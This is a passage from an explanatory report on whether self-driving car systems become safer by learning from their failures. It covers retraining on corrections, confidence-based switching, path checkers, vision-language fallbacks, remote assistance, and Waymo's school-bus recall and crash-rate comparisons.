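L = L(new) + L(stored) + 0.25 D(stored) + 0.25 L(ordinary).

Each L is the error on one kind of example. D measures how far the policy's current ranking of the paths has moved from the ranking saved with each correction. It therefore helps the policy retain information about which paths were bad as well as which was best.

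On 272 difficult nuPlan scenes, Gong and colleagues compared the full method with two reduced versions.

| Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New corrections only | 60.67 | 71.29 | 75.37 | 76.12 | 79.51 | 76.17 |
| Full method without ordinary recordings | 60.67 | 72.44 | 78.34 | 80.89 | 83.18 | 82.64 |
| Full method | 60.67 | 71.64 | 78.63 | 80.70 | 83.00 | 83.52 |

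The memory made almost no difference in the first round, when there were no earlier corrections to reuse. By the fifth round, the policy trained only on new corrections was more than seven points behind the full method and had lost over three points in a single round. Chance could explain part of that drop, but this policy had trailed the full method since the second round.

A policy's overall score can rise while one of its separate scores gets worse. In the first round of the full method, the collision score improved from 75.55 to 91.36, but progress fell from 94.81 to 74.68 because the policy had become much more cautious. Later rounds recovered most of the progress. Between the third and fifth rounds, the overall score rose by almost three points while the collision score fell from 94.85 to 93.20. A developer looking only at the overall score would have released a version that did slightly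 worse on collisions.

Gong and colleagues also ran the method for up to ten rounds. Their best score was 86.54, slightly above the 85.96 for a replay of the human's drive. But scores fluctuated from round to round, so the highest of ten overstates how well a typical late round did.

The main weakness of the test is that the policy practised on the same scenes used to score it. Extra training on human recordings from those scenes raised the score only to 60.79, so copying the recorded drives cannot explain the gain. But the corrections may still be specific to those scenes. When the other cars reacted to the policy instead of replaying their recorded movements, its score rose from 65.25 to 78.38 over the five rounds, which is evidence that the corrections work in somewhat different traffic on the same streets.

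The researchers also report large gains on two broader sets of scenes, and conclude that the method preserves general driving ability. But they retrained the policy separately for each set. A fairer test of forgetting would be to train the policy on the difficult scenes and then run it on the broader ones. The lack of such a test may also explain why leaving out ordinary recordings seemed to do so little harm.

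### Improvement with a guarantee

An older approach keeps a default driving policy and uses the learned policy only where it is likely to do better. In *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021) switch to the learned policy when the rule-based default seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high. They intended this to make even a poorly trained policy useful.

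Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, developed this into DCARL, which learns from data collected while driving. They state that more training "always improves or maintains its current performance", and that the system matches or beats the default at every stage. If J₀ is the default's expected performance and J₁, J₂ and so on are the system's after successive stages of training, the guarantee is

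J₀ ≤ J₁ ≤ J₂ ≤ …

A simplified argument shows how switching can produce such a guarantee. Let D(s) be the reward the default would earn from situation s onward, and let L(s) be a cautious estimate of the reward for taking the learned action once and then returning to the default. The car takes the learned action only if L(s) is greater than D(s). If L(s) never exceeds the true reward, each switch can only help. Adding the switches one step at a time, as in DAgger's proof, shows that the combined system does at least as well as the default. Later stages can repeat the test with the combined system as the new default.

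Engineers can estimate a policy's score cautiously by training several networks on different random samples of the data and using a low value from their predictions. Suppose the default policy has an expected score of 4 points, and five networks predict 9, 8, 7, 6 and 2 points for overtaking. The lowest prediction is below 4, so the default policy stays in control. If the predictions range from 6 to 8 after training on more data, the learned policy may overtake.

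The guarantee therefore depends on several assumptions:

- The cautious estimate must really be no higher than the true reward wherever the car switches. Five networks can agree and all be wrong.
- Traffic must keep behaving as it did in the data.
- The system's description of the situation must include everything that affects the outcome, which it does not if a child is hidden behind a van.
- The reward must measure good driving. If it ignores driving in the oncoming lane, a higher J may mean more of it.

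Even when all of these hold, the guarantee is only that the system performs no worse than the default. If the default would hit a wall across the road, a system that also hits it still satisfies J₀ ≤ J₁. Where data are scarce, the estimates should disagree, which leaves the default in control, so the system should improve least in undertrained scenarios.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues tested DCARL in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, which they demonstrated at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. DCARL handles planning, while separate software handles perception and control. Applying it to an end-to-end policy would require estimating confidence from camera images, including images unlike any in the data.

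No finite amount of driving can make such an estimate certain, so a practical guarantee has to allow some chance of error. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user choose a minimum performance ρ and a risk δ. Their algorithm ensures that

P(performance of the returned policy < ρ) ≤ δ.

They also describe a version that repeats the process to produce several improvements.

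Small risks add up over many releases. If each of 60 monthly releases had an independent 5% chance of falling below the minimum, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 95% (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). To keep the total risk below 5%, a company could allow each release a risk of about 0.08% (0.05/60). If the evidence consists of driving without a failure, the distance needed is proportional to −ln δ, where δ is the risk allowed per release. Each release would therefore need about 2.4 times as much failure-free driving as it would if its allowed risk were 5%.

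### From ten rounds to years of updates

World Engine succeeded for one round, R2SE added data in five stages, and R2LPL ran for five rounds in its main test and up to ten in its longest. Among the earlier studies of takeovers, *TakeAD* ran four rounds and Xiaomi's ran three. DCARL treats improvement as a continuous process rather than separate releases. A company that updated its cars every month would exceed R2LPL's ten rounds in less than a year.

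The longer tests also kept conditions unusually stable. R2LPL reused the same scenes in every round, and R2SE's five batches came from one dataset. Over several years, a fleet may get new cameras, enter new countries and meet drivers who have learned to exploit cautious robotaxis. Some stored corrections will become outdated, and a memory of fixed size will have to drop others. These studies do not show whether a policy can keep a correction from its third update through its sixtieth as these conditions change.

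Developers could measure whether retraining makes a policy worse by testing each release on the failures from every round and a broad sample of ordinary driving. They would permanently hold back some of these scenes from training.

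## What protects people in a situation the policy has not learned?

Retraining after a failure cannot protect people near the first car to encounter a new situation, such as a burning van. They depend on safeguards that work during the drive. A separate program can reject dangerous paths, the car can slow down when a scene looks unfamiliar, a vision-language model can interpret odd scenes, and remote staff can answer questions. In simulation, a system that combined path checks with a language model raised one policy's success on unfamiliar routes from 53% to 81%, but the simulator paused while the language model ran, so the result does not account for that delay.

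### Checking each planned path

A path checker predicts where nearby road users will be and rejects any path on which the car would hit something, leave the road or break a traffic law. Some of the Fail2Drive policies kept driving into a blocked road, and a checker that had detected the obstacle could have stopped them.

Waymo runs such a checker on its cars and describes it as a separate, AI-based "hard backstop" that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's main model produces explicit representations of objects and road layouts partly so that the checker can test paths against them. Waymo calls the checker independent, but wrote in a December 2025 post that the model that generates the paths also generates signals for validating them. If the checker relied on that model to detect a pedestrian and the model missed them, the model could propose an unsafe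 path and the checker could approve it.

*AutoAgent0*, the October 2026 paper on adding a recovery system to existing policies, sets out its own checker in full. Each path gets the score

no collision × on the road × pedestrian margin × (5 × time margin + 5 × progress + 2 × lane keeping) / 12.

Every term lies between 0 and 1, and a path needs a score of at least 0.43 to pass. A predicted collision within 1.5 seconds, or 3 seconds for a pedestrian, makes the score zero. The checker looks further ahead when the car would need longer to stop. A path that makes no progress and ends far from the lane centre scores at most 5/12 (0.42) and fails, but one that comes too close to another vehicle can still score 7/12 (0.58) and pass. In the main configuration, the checker used the map only to check the end of the path, so a path that cut across a pavement on the way could also pass.

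The researchers tried stricter and looser limits on 34 Fail2Drive routes.

| Minimum score | Routes completed successfully | Collisions | Routes that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.43 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 26 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.84 | 22 | 0 | 12 |

The strictest limit prevented every collision, but on 12 routes the car ended up at or near a standstill until time ran out. The checker rejects bad paths but doesn't supply good ones. On the full benchmark, adding only the checker to the SparseDriveV2 policy cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route but also lowered the success rate from 63.4% to 60.0%.

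A checker also lets through any mistake its rules don't cover. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back freeway traffic while officers cleared debris. As Potter recounts in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, a driverless Waymo edged towards a gap near the patrol cars until officers closed it. A checker that tests only for collisions and road edges would allow a car to drive through an empty gap, or to pass a burning vehicle in a free lane.

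### Noticing that a scene is unfamiliar

One possible warning sign is that the policy can't decide between paths. If it assigns probabilities p to n candidate paths, their normalised entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p / ln n.

H is 0 when one path has all the probability and 1 when all n paths are equally likely. *AutoAgent0* compares its own system with a monitor that combines H, calculated over 32 paths, with how narrowly the best path beats the second-best. If the combined value stays high for three updates in a row, the monitor sends a request for the car to slow down and, if the warning persists, to stop.

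The monitor reduced SparseDriveV2's successes from 60 to 48 on 80 familiar routes and from 42 to 26 on 80 changed ones. In one run with a pedestrian in the lane, the warning never lasted three updates, and the car hit the pedestrian. Uncertainty is a poor measure of danger because it can come from a choice between two good paths, and a policy can have little of it when choosing a bad one.

The researchers also adapted an existing method, AESOP, which compares a description of the scene with stored descriptions of ordinary driving. When the scene looks unusual, a language model decides whether to continue or stop. That version succeeded on 42 familiar and 36 changed routes, again fewer than the policy alone. The researchers tested their own versions of competing methods and ran each route only once, so the results don't rule out better monitors.

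Conflicting sensor data are another clue. If lidar detects something solid where the camera-based detector finds nothing, that is a reason to slow the car down, even if the system can't identify the object.

After a warning, the car needs a fallback. DCARL hands control to a baseline policy, while many robotaxis pull over or stop. Some places are dangerous to stop in, so a fallback has to choose where to stop as well as when. On 7 March 2026, an empty Waymo in Texas stopped between a railway crossing's barrier arm and the tracks, and a train went past. BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* reports that the warning lights had just begun to flash, and that the car's software had calculated that braking before the arm risked a collision from behind. In a statement quoted in MotorBiscuit's *Waymo Pauses Railroad Crossings After Heart-Stopping Texas Train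 Near-Miss*, Waymo said the car had stopped more than 2.5 metres from the tracks, but the company temporarily restricted its cars' use of similar crossings.

### A language model for odd scenes

A vision-language model may recognise a burning vehicle even if the driving data contain none, because it has learned from a much wider range of images and text. Waymo trains its version with Google's Gemini. In the company's example, the model can signal the car to turn around or take another route when it sees a burning vehicle. Waymo also uses it to interpret a police officer's hand signals at the scene of a collision.

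Waymo says these models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own. A faster part of its system therefore handles immediate reactions, while the language model supplies hints about what the scene means. Waymo's two posts give no figures for how often the hints are right.

*AutoAgent0* measured the delay for three models. The median was 4.4 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 4.7 for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 8.9 for Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model that the researchers ran themselves. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 65 metres in 4.7 seconds. A delay of that length may be short enough for a fire visible from 200 metres away, but is far too long when a child steps out from behind a van.

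### Finding a way out

AutoAgent0 leaves the driving policy's weights unchanged and adds a system around it:

1. A separate detector lists nearby objects, and the system corrects the list using other sensor data and, in some cases, a language model.
2. The checker scores the policy's paths, and the car follows the best one that passes.
3. If none passes, the language model looks at the front-camera images and the reasons for rejection, then picks from a library of 15 manoeuvres. These include waiting, reversing and borrowing the next lane to pass an obstacle.
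4. An ordinary program generates versions of that manoeuvre with different distances and speeds, and the checker scores each one.
5. If they all fail, the language model receives the reasons and chooses again. After a limited number of attempts, the car brakes.

The researchers added this system to three policies and tested them on Fail2Drive.

| Policy | Familiar routes, alone | Familiar routes, with AutoAgent0 | Changed routes, alone | Changed routes, with AutoAgent0 |
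|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 36.3% | 69.0% | 27.6% | 69.0% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0% | 85.7% | 52.7% | 81.0% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 95.3% | 75.0% | 85.3% |

Most of the newly successful routes had previously ended in collisions. Many of the remaining failures were stops in tight spaces where no manoeuvre in the library fit.

Choosing the right manoeuvre mattered more than having a library of them. With SparseDriveV2, braking whenever no path passed gave a success rate of 74.0% across both kinds of route, and picking manoeuvres at random gave 73.0%. Letting the language model choose and retry without feedback raised the rate to 77.3%, and telling it why its last choice had failed raised it to 83.4%. Driving around obstacles is riskier than waiting behind them, so collisions rose from 0.050 per route with braking alone to 0.145 with the full system, still about a third of the policy's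 original rate.

The comparison also gave the system advantages unrelated to recovery. UniAD and SparseDriveV2 normally use only cameras, while AutoAgent0 added lidar and radar. The researchers also trained extra detectors for pedestrians and fixed obstacles on 4,351 simulated frames, and didn't test how much of the gain came from them. They did not use these detectors on NavSafe-∞, a photorealistic benchmark of 280 dangerous situations, where SparseDriveV2's success rate still rose from 48.8% to 63.6%, though its comfort score fell from 93.4 to 76.0.

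A bigger problem for real cars is that the simulator paused whenever the language model was choosing a manoeuvre, so a van four seconds from impact was still four seconds away when the answer arrived. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't show the system could protect anyone during such a delay on a real road, where a separate low-level safety system would have to keep working.

### Asking a person

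Remote assistance lets a car send a question to a human. *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 such agents on duty at a time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. They give advice but don't control the car directly. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Tesla's remote staff can also drive a car at up to 10 mph. Markey asked seven companies how often their cars need help, and all refused to say.

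Remote help works only if the car detects that it needs help and can wait safely for the answer. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and the person helping then has to look at the scene and decide, which is too slow for a sudden emergency.

The agent's answer can also be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, on a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent the agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and five human drivers also passed the bus.

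All seven companies had told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But a car requests help because its software can't determine what to do, so it is poorly equipped to detect a wrong answer.

Remote help can fail when many cars run into the same problem at once. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

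This can happen quickly. If each request takes 30 seconds to answer, 70 agents can handle 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars each send a request every five minutes, 200 requests arrive each minute, so the backlog initially grows by 60 a minute.

The power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency services after an earthquake or fire. Some of the stopped cars blocked one another, and Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car separately. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

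### One learned system or a separate check

Waymo argues that an independent check on pure end-to-end systems is essential because nobody can easily see how they reach a decision, which risks "black box failures". Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said the company had found that such systems don't meet its safety standard in a service as large as its own (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). He added that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and a car can't undo a mistake. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry also favour Waymo, which has a head start.

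Tesla's best argument is that much of good driving is easier to learn than to code. "Codifying human values is incredibly difficult," writes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, in a passage that qwagrox reproduces in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*. His example, reported by Teslarati, is judging whether animals beside the road intend to cross. He says Tesla's fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, so even very rare events should appear in its data. He answers the objection that the network is a black box by pointing to tools for interpreting it and a learned simulator for testing it.

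Wayve's case also depends on generalisation. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, expects the system to generalise to new markets. If it also generalises to unfamiliar events, better training might prevent more harm than a longer list of rules.

A checker that never lets a car hit a barrier follows a sensible rule, but it would have kept a driverless Waymo on trolley tracks in San Diego on 17 November 2026. The car became stranded there with the crossing gates down, and The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* describes how it reversed through a gate arm to get clear.

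The two sides agree more than they appear to. Waymo itself warns against "brittle human priors", and its checker uses reinforcement learning as well as fixed limits. A company that trains a driving policy end to end can still check the paths the policy produces.

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). The ban is evidence that a layered system like Waymo's is not enough to protect people, but it doesn't show that the same cars would have done better without the checker.

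To settle the dispute, researchers would need to run the same policy with and without a checker in the same situations, counting the stalls and needless braking the checker causes as well as the collisions it prevents. They would then repeat the test with larger policies trained on more data. The results would favour Tesla and Wayve if the checker's benefit disappeared as policies improved, and Waymo if it persisted in unfamiliar situations.

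*AutoAgent0* comes closest to such a test, and both sides could cite it. On changed routes, the added system raised the success rate by 41 percentage points for the weakest policy and 10 for the strongest. On familiar routes, the strongest policy gained almost nothing. But the three policies differ in design as well as ability, and the system adds sensors and recovery manoeuvres as well as the checker.

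A company could record every path its checker rejects on real roads and simulate what would have happened if the car had followed it. No company appears to have published such a study. Comparing crash rates between companies can't replace it, because their cars also differ in sensors, maps, routes and human supervision.

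## Have cars on the road become safer by learning from their failures?

Robotaxi companies find and repair faults in their software, but no public record shows that crashes have fallen because their driving systems learned from failures. The repair outsiders can follow most closely concerns Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses. Waymo finished updating its fleet on 17 November 2025. A year later, the US regulator opened a new inquiry because most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that comparison doesn't show whether the cars have become safer over time.

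### The school-bus fault

In every US state, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm (a folding stop sign on its side) extended. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into Waymo on 17 October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a driverless Waymo came out of a side street on 22 September and stopped beside a bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the far side. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the investigators thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

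Waymo gave its explanation in the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that stop them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. This sometimes led the software to judge that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and to move the car on.

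The features for keeping out of the way were older and had not caused this behaviour before. They went wrong because of an update to a different part of the system, the predictions. Engineers who tested only the new predictions could have found them more accurate than the old ones and still missed the problem.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
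| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring picks up the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its inquiry |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected cars in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a new query into 2,895 cars |

A software recall is a formal report of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns all the cars and had already updated their software when it filed the recall. The last car was updated eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

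### Violations after the update

Austin's school district has cameras on all its buses, so it has unusually good evidence of illegal passing. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to Waymo dated 20 November, states that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the school year began, or about 1.5 times a week. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place.

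Those five violations are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo did not finish the rollout until 17 November and some of the cars may still have been running the old version. Later violations are stronger evidence, because every car had the update by then. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further ones on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The district's total had reached 24.

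It is hard to tell whether the rate had fallen by then. There were five violations in the eight weeks after the letter, compared with an earlier rate of 1.5 a week, but those eight weeks included the winter holidays. If schools were closed for three of those weeks, the old rate would have produced seven or eight violations on average, with about a one-in-four chance of five or fewer.

The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during school travel hours, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its November update was sufficient and had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

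Waymo did collect more data with the district's help. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district offered its buses and a parking lot for tests in early December. Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session. Waymo described it to FOX 7 Austin as "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions", which suggests the engineers were also looking for trouble recognising the buses' signals. That would be a different fault from the one in the recall.

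Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said there were two or three more violations after the session. Those violations are weak evidence about the value of the data, because engineers would have needed time to turn it into an update.

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January, the car was the first vehicle to stop, so the part of its behaviour that Waymo had repaired apparently worked. It drove on only after the remote agent answered wrongly. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of this or the other Austin incidents.

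### The regulator's second look

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The filing refers to "a large number of reported incidents", "a majority" of them after 17 November 2025. It withholds the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). A query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

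Waymo replied that it had "made significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March.

The fix may have helped even though a majority of the incidents came after it. Suppose NHTSA counted 12 incidents in the 13 weeks before 17 November and 18 afterwards. If the 18 were spread over 36 school weeks, the weekly rate fell by nearly half. If they all came in the first 14 school weeks, it rose by about 40%. The fleet was also growing, so even a constant number of incidents could mean fewer per mile. NHTSA presumably has the dates needed to calculate the weekly rates, but it has published only that a majority of the incidents came after the fix.

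Waymo's statement that the citations stopped in March would fit the second pattern, a rise or a plateau followed by an abrupt end. The statement is more credible than a company's reassurances usually are, because the Austin cameras record violations whether or not Waymo notices them. There were roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. If violations had continued at one every four school weeks, far below the earlier rate in Austin, the chance of none in that time would be e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%.

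If the statement is complete, something probably did improve. The cause may have been a later software update, better instructions to remote staff, or routes that avoid buses at certain hours. The November 2025 fix alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, given the violations that winter. Also, not every incident leads to a citation, since someone has to record the event, review it and decide to issue a ticket.

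### How Waymo made the fix

According to the recall report, the fix stops the software from prioritising moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. The same release included other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, which the report does not list.

Engineers could produce such a change by writing a rule that a car must stay put while the stop arm is out, retraining part of the system on recorded encounters, or using reinforcement learning with a penalty for setting off too early. Waymo has not disclosed which method it used. The wording sounds most like a change in priorities between two existing behaviours, though it could also describe a retrained model.

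Waymo's posts about its learning loops describe a general process, and nothing in the recall connects this repair with it. The recall does document the start of such a loop. Waymo's monitoring flagged a car that had slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then driven on, and its engineers investigated after the rate of such events rose. The case is therefore good evidence that Waymo detects failures and responds to them, but it provides no evidence for or against reinforcement learning.

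The repair also passed Waymo's validation before release. Either the tests did not include the situations that went wrong in December, or those situations had causes that the repair was not meant to address. The second explanation has some support, because the district had counted 19 violations in Austin alone by 20 November, while Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault. Some violations may not have led to a citation, but others may have come from faults that the recall does not cover.

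### Other repairs

Waymo's other recalls differ in how far the company had got with a repair when it filed.

NHTSA (2025) records a recall of 1,212 cars that could hit chains and gates across the road, and all of them had new software by 26 December 2024. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) covers a fault that Waymo could not fix immediately. Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (2026) reports another recall in June 2026, prompted by 13 incidents at freeway roadworks in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) covers two more in November.

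| Recall | Fault | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hitting chains and gates | Software update, completed before the recall |
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | Software update, completed before the recall |
| May 2026 | Driving into flooded roads | Tighter weather limits and new maps, with a software fix to follow |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | No freeway driving until a software update |
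| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update, completed before the recall |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, with no final fix yet |

The freeway cases are the closest parallel to the school buses. Waymo began installing its update on June 16 and started returning cars to freeways on June 25, according to NHTSA (2026). By November, Waymo was recalling 4,488 cars after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company still had no final remedy. The two recalls may involve different software errors, but the danger to road workers is much the same.

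Several of these responses made people safer without teaching the cars anything. A car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, and a car that stops operating in heavy rain is less likely to reach a flooded road. These measures are sensible and protect people sooner than retraining would. But they would also lower a company's crash rate, so someone who saw only the rate might think the driving system had learned.

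The list of recalls doesn't measure safety either, because a company that searches its logs carefully and reports what it finds will have more recalls than one that doesn't. The number of cars per recall has risen mainly because the fleet has grown.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo told FOX 7 Austin in January 2026 that its cars had "12x fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians compared to human benchmarks", a reduction of about 92%. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports the company's broader claim of a fivefold reduction in injury crashes.

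To measure whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers, researchers divide a fleet's crashes by the miles it has driven and compare that rate with an estimated rate for people driving in similar places. The fleet's rate is fairly reliable because its operator records mileage and must report crashes to NHTSA. The human rate is harder to estimate because many minor crashes are never reported to the police.

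Suppose human drivers in a city have four police-reported injury crashes per million miles, and a robotaxi fleet has one. The fleet looks four times as safe. But if a third of human injury crashes go unreported, the true human rate is six, and the fleet is six times as safe. Analysts therefore adjust the human rate upwards, and the fleet's estimated safety advantage depends partly on the size of that adjustment.

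The human benchmark also has to suit the comparison. Human averages include drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and 20-year-old cars with bad brakes. Comparing a robotaxi with the average is fair for judging whether replacing today's traffic would prevent injuries, but less informative for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional in a new car. Road type and time of day matter too. For example, injury crashes per mile are less common on freeways than on city streets.

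Small crash counts add uncertainty to the ratio. If a fleet has five crashes of some kind where the human benchmark predicts 60, it has fewer by a factor of 12. But five crashes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average from 1.6 to 11.7, so the true factor could be from about five to 37. Even a factor of five would be a large benefit, so there is much more uncertainty about how much safer the cars are than about whether they are safer at all.

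The most serious weakness is that both figures come from Waymo, which has an interest in the choice of benchmark. A reader can't judge that choice from a ratio quoted in a press statement.

In Austin, the school district's police disputed that a comparison with human drivers was relevant. Waymo's 24 citations were a tiny share of the more than 7,000 they had issued for passing buses. But Waymo was cited repeatedly, whereas about 98% of those who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second, according to Travis Pickford, an assistant chief.

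The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one way, because a single company answers for all of its cars in the city. If a different person had driven on each of those occasions, all 24 would have been first offences. The 98% also doesn't prove that human drivers learn from tickets, since someone who passes a bus illegally once may not be in the same situation again for months.

But Pickford did identify the intended benefit of fleet learning. A ticket gives only one human driver a reason to drive differently, whereas a fleet runs the same software in every car, so one ticket could in principle lead to a correction in all of them. By that standard, the repeated violations in December were disappointing, even if Waymo's cars passed fewer buses per encounter than the human drivers around them.

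### Tesla, Cruise and the child in Santa Monica

For Tesla, the public evidence is mostly federal investigations, and opening an investigation doesn't establish a defect or a crash rate. In October 2024, NHTSA opened one into the company's Full Self-Driving software after four crashes in poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian. It opened a second in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports of cars running red lights and moving into oncoming lanes.

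Tesla's record is also difficult to compare with Waymo's because a human driver supervises the software in customers' cars. If the software steers toward a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel in time, no crash appears in the data. A falling crash rate could therefore mean that the software has improved, that drivers are watching it more closely, or that they have learned from its failures which junctions to handle themselves.

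In San Francisco in October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about six metres. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so the repaired cars never drove enough without supervision to show how well the change worked.

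Investigations also cover crashes that a human driver might have had. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened a federal investigation five days later (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Such a crash counts as one injury crash whether the car drove carelessly or braked as hard as physically possible. To know whether there was anything to learn, an investigator has to reconstruct what the car could have seen and when.

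### Safer than people, or safer than before

A fleet can be safer than human drivers without having improved since its first day. To show that it became safer by learning from its failures, researchers have to compare it with its own past and establish that the learning caused the improvement. A fleet could improve in this way and still be less safe than human drivers.

Testing the second claim would require crash rates for successive software versions in comparable driving. No company appears to have published such figures. Annual crash rates are a poor substitute because much besides the software changes in a year.

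The mix of roads is enough to produce an apparent improvement. Suppose a fleet has two injury crashes per million miles downtown and half a crash per million in the suburbs. In its first year, it does 80% of its driving downtown, which gives an overall rate of

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7.

In the second year, it expands into the suburbs and downtown driving falls to 40%:

0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1.

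The overall rate has dropped by 35%, even though the cars drive exactly as they did before. Expanding into a snowy city could hide a real improvement in the same way.

New hardware is another possible cause. Waymo's fleet includes both a fifth and a sixth generation of its driving system, and the November 2026 school-bus query covers only the fifth. If crash rates fell as newer cars arrived, better sensors might be the reason. Rules about where the cars drive also change. Waymo's cars stayed off freeways for part of June 2026 and again from November, which altered the fleet's average crash rate without any change in driving skill. Other drivers who have shared streets with robotaxis for two years may also have learned that the cars wait longer at junctions, and so rear-end them less often.

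Even a clean comparison between two versions would not show what caused the difference, because a release usually contains many changes. The November 2025 update combined the repair for the known fault with other school-bus improvements, so a fall in violations could have come from either. To show that learning from failures made the cars safer, a company would have to train two versions that differed only in whether the training data included the recorded failures, and then put both on the road. Researchers routinely make such comparisons in simulation. Few companies would want to make one on public roads, because they would have to explain after a crash why they had knowingly left the corrections out of some cars.

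### How many miles a comparison needs

About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, which also exposed the weakness of Huawei's road test, a fleet with no deaths would need

3 / (1.2 / 100 million) = 250 million miles

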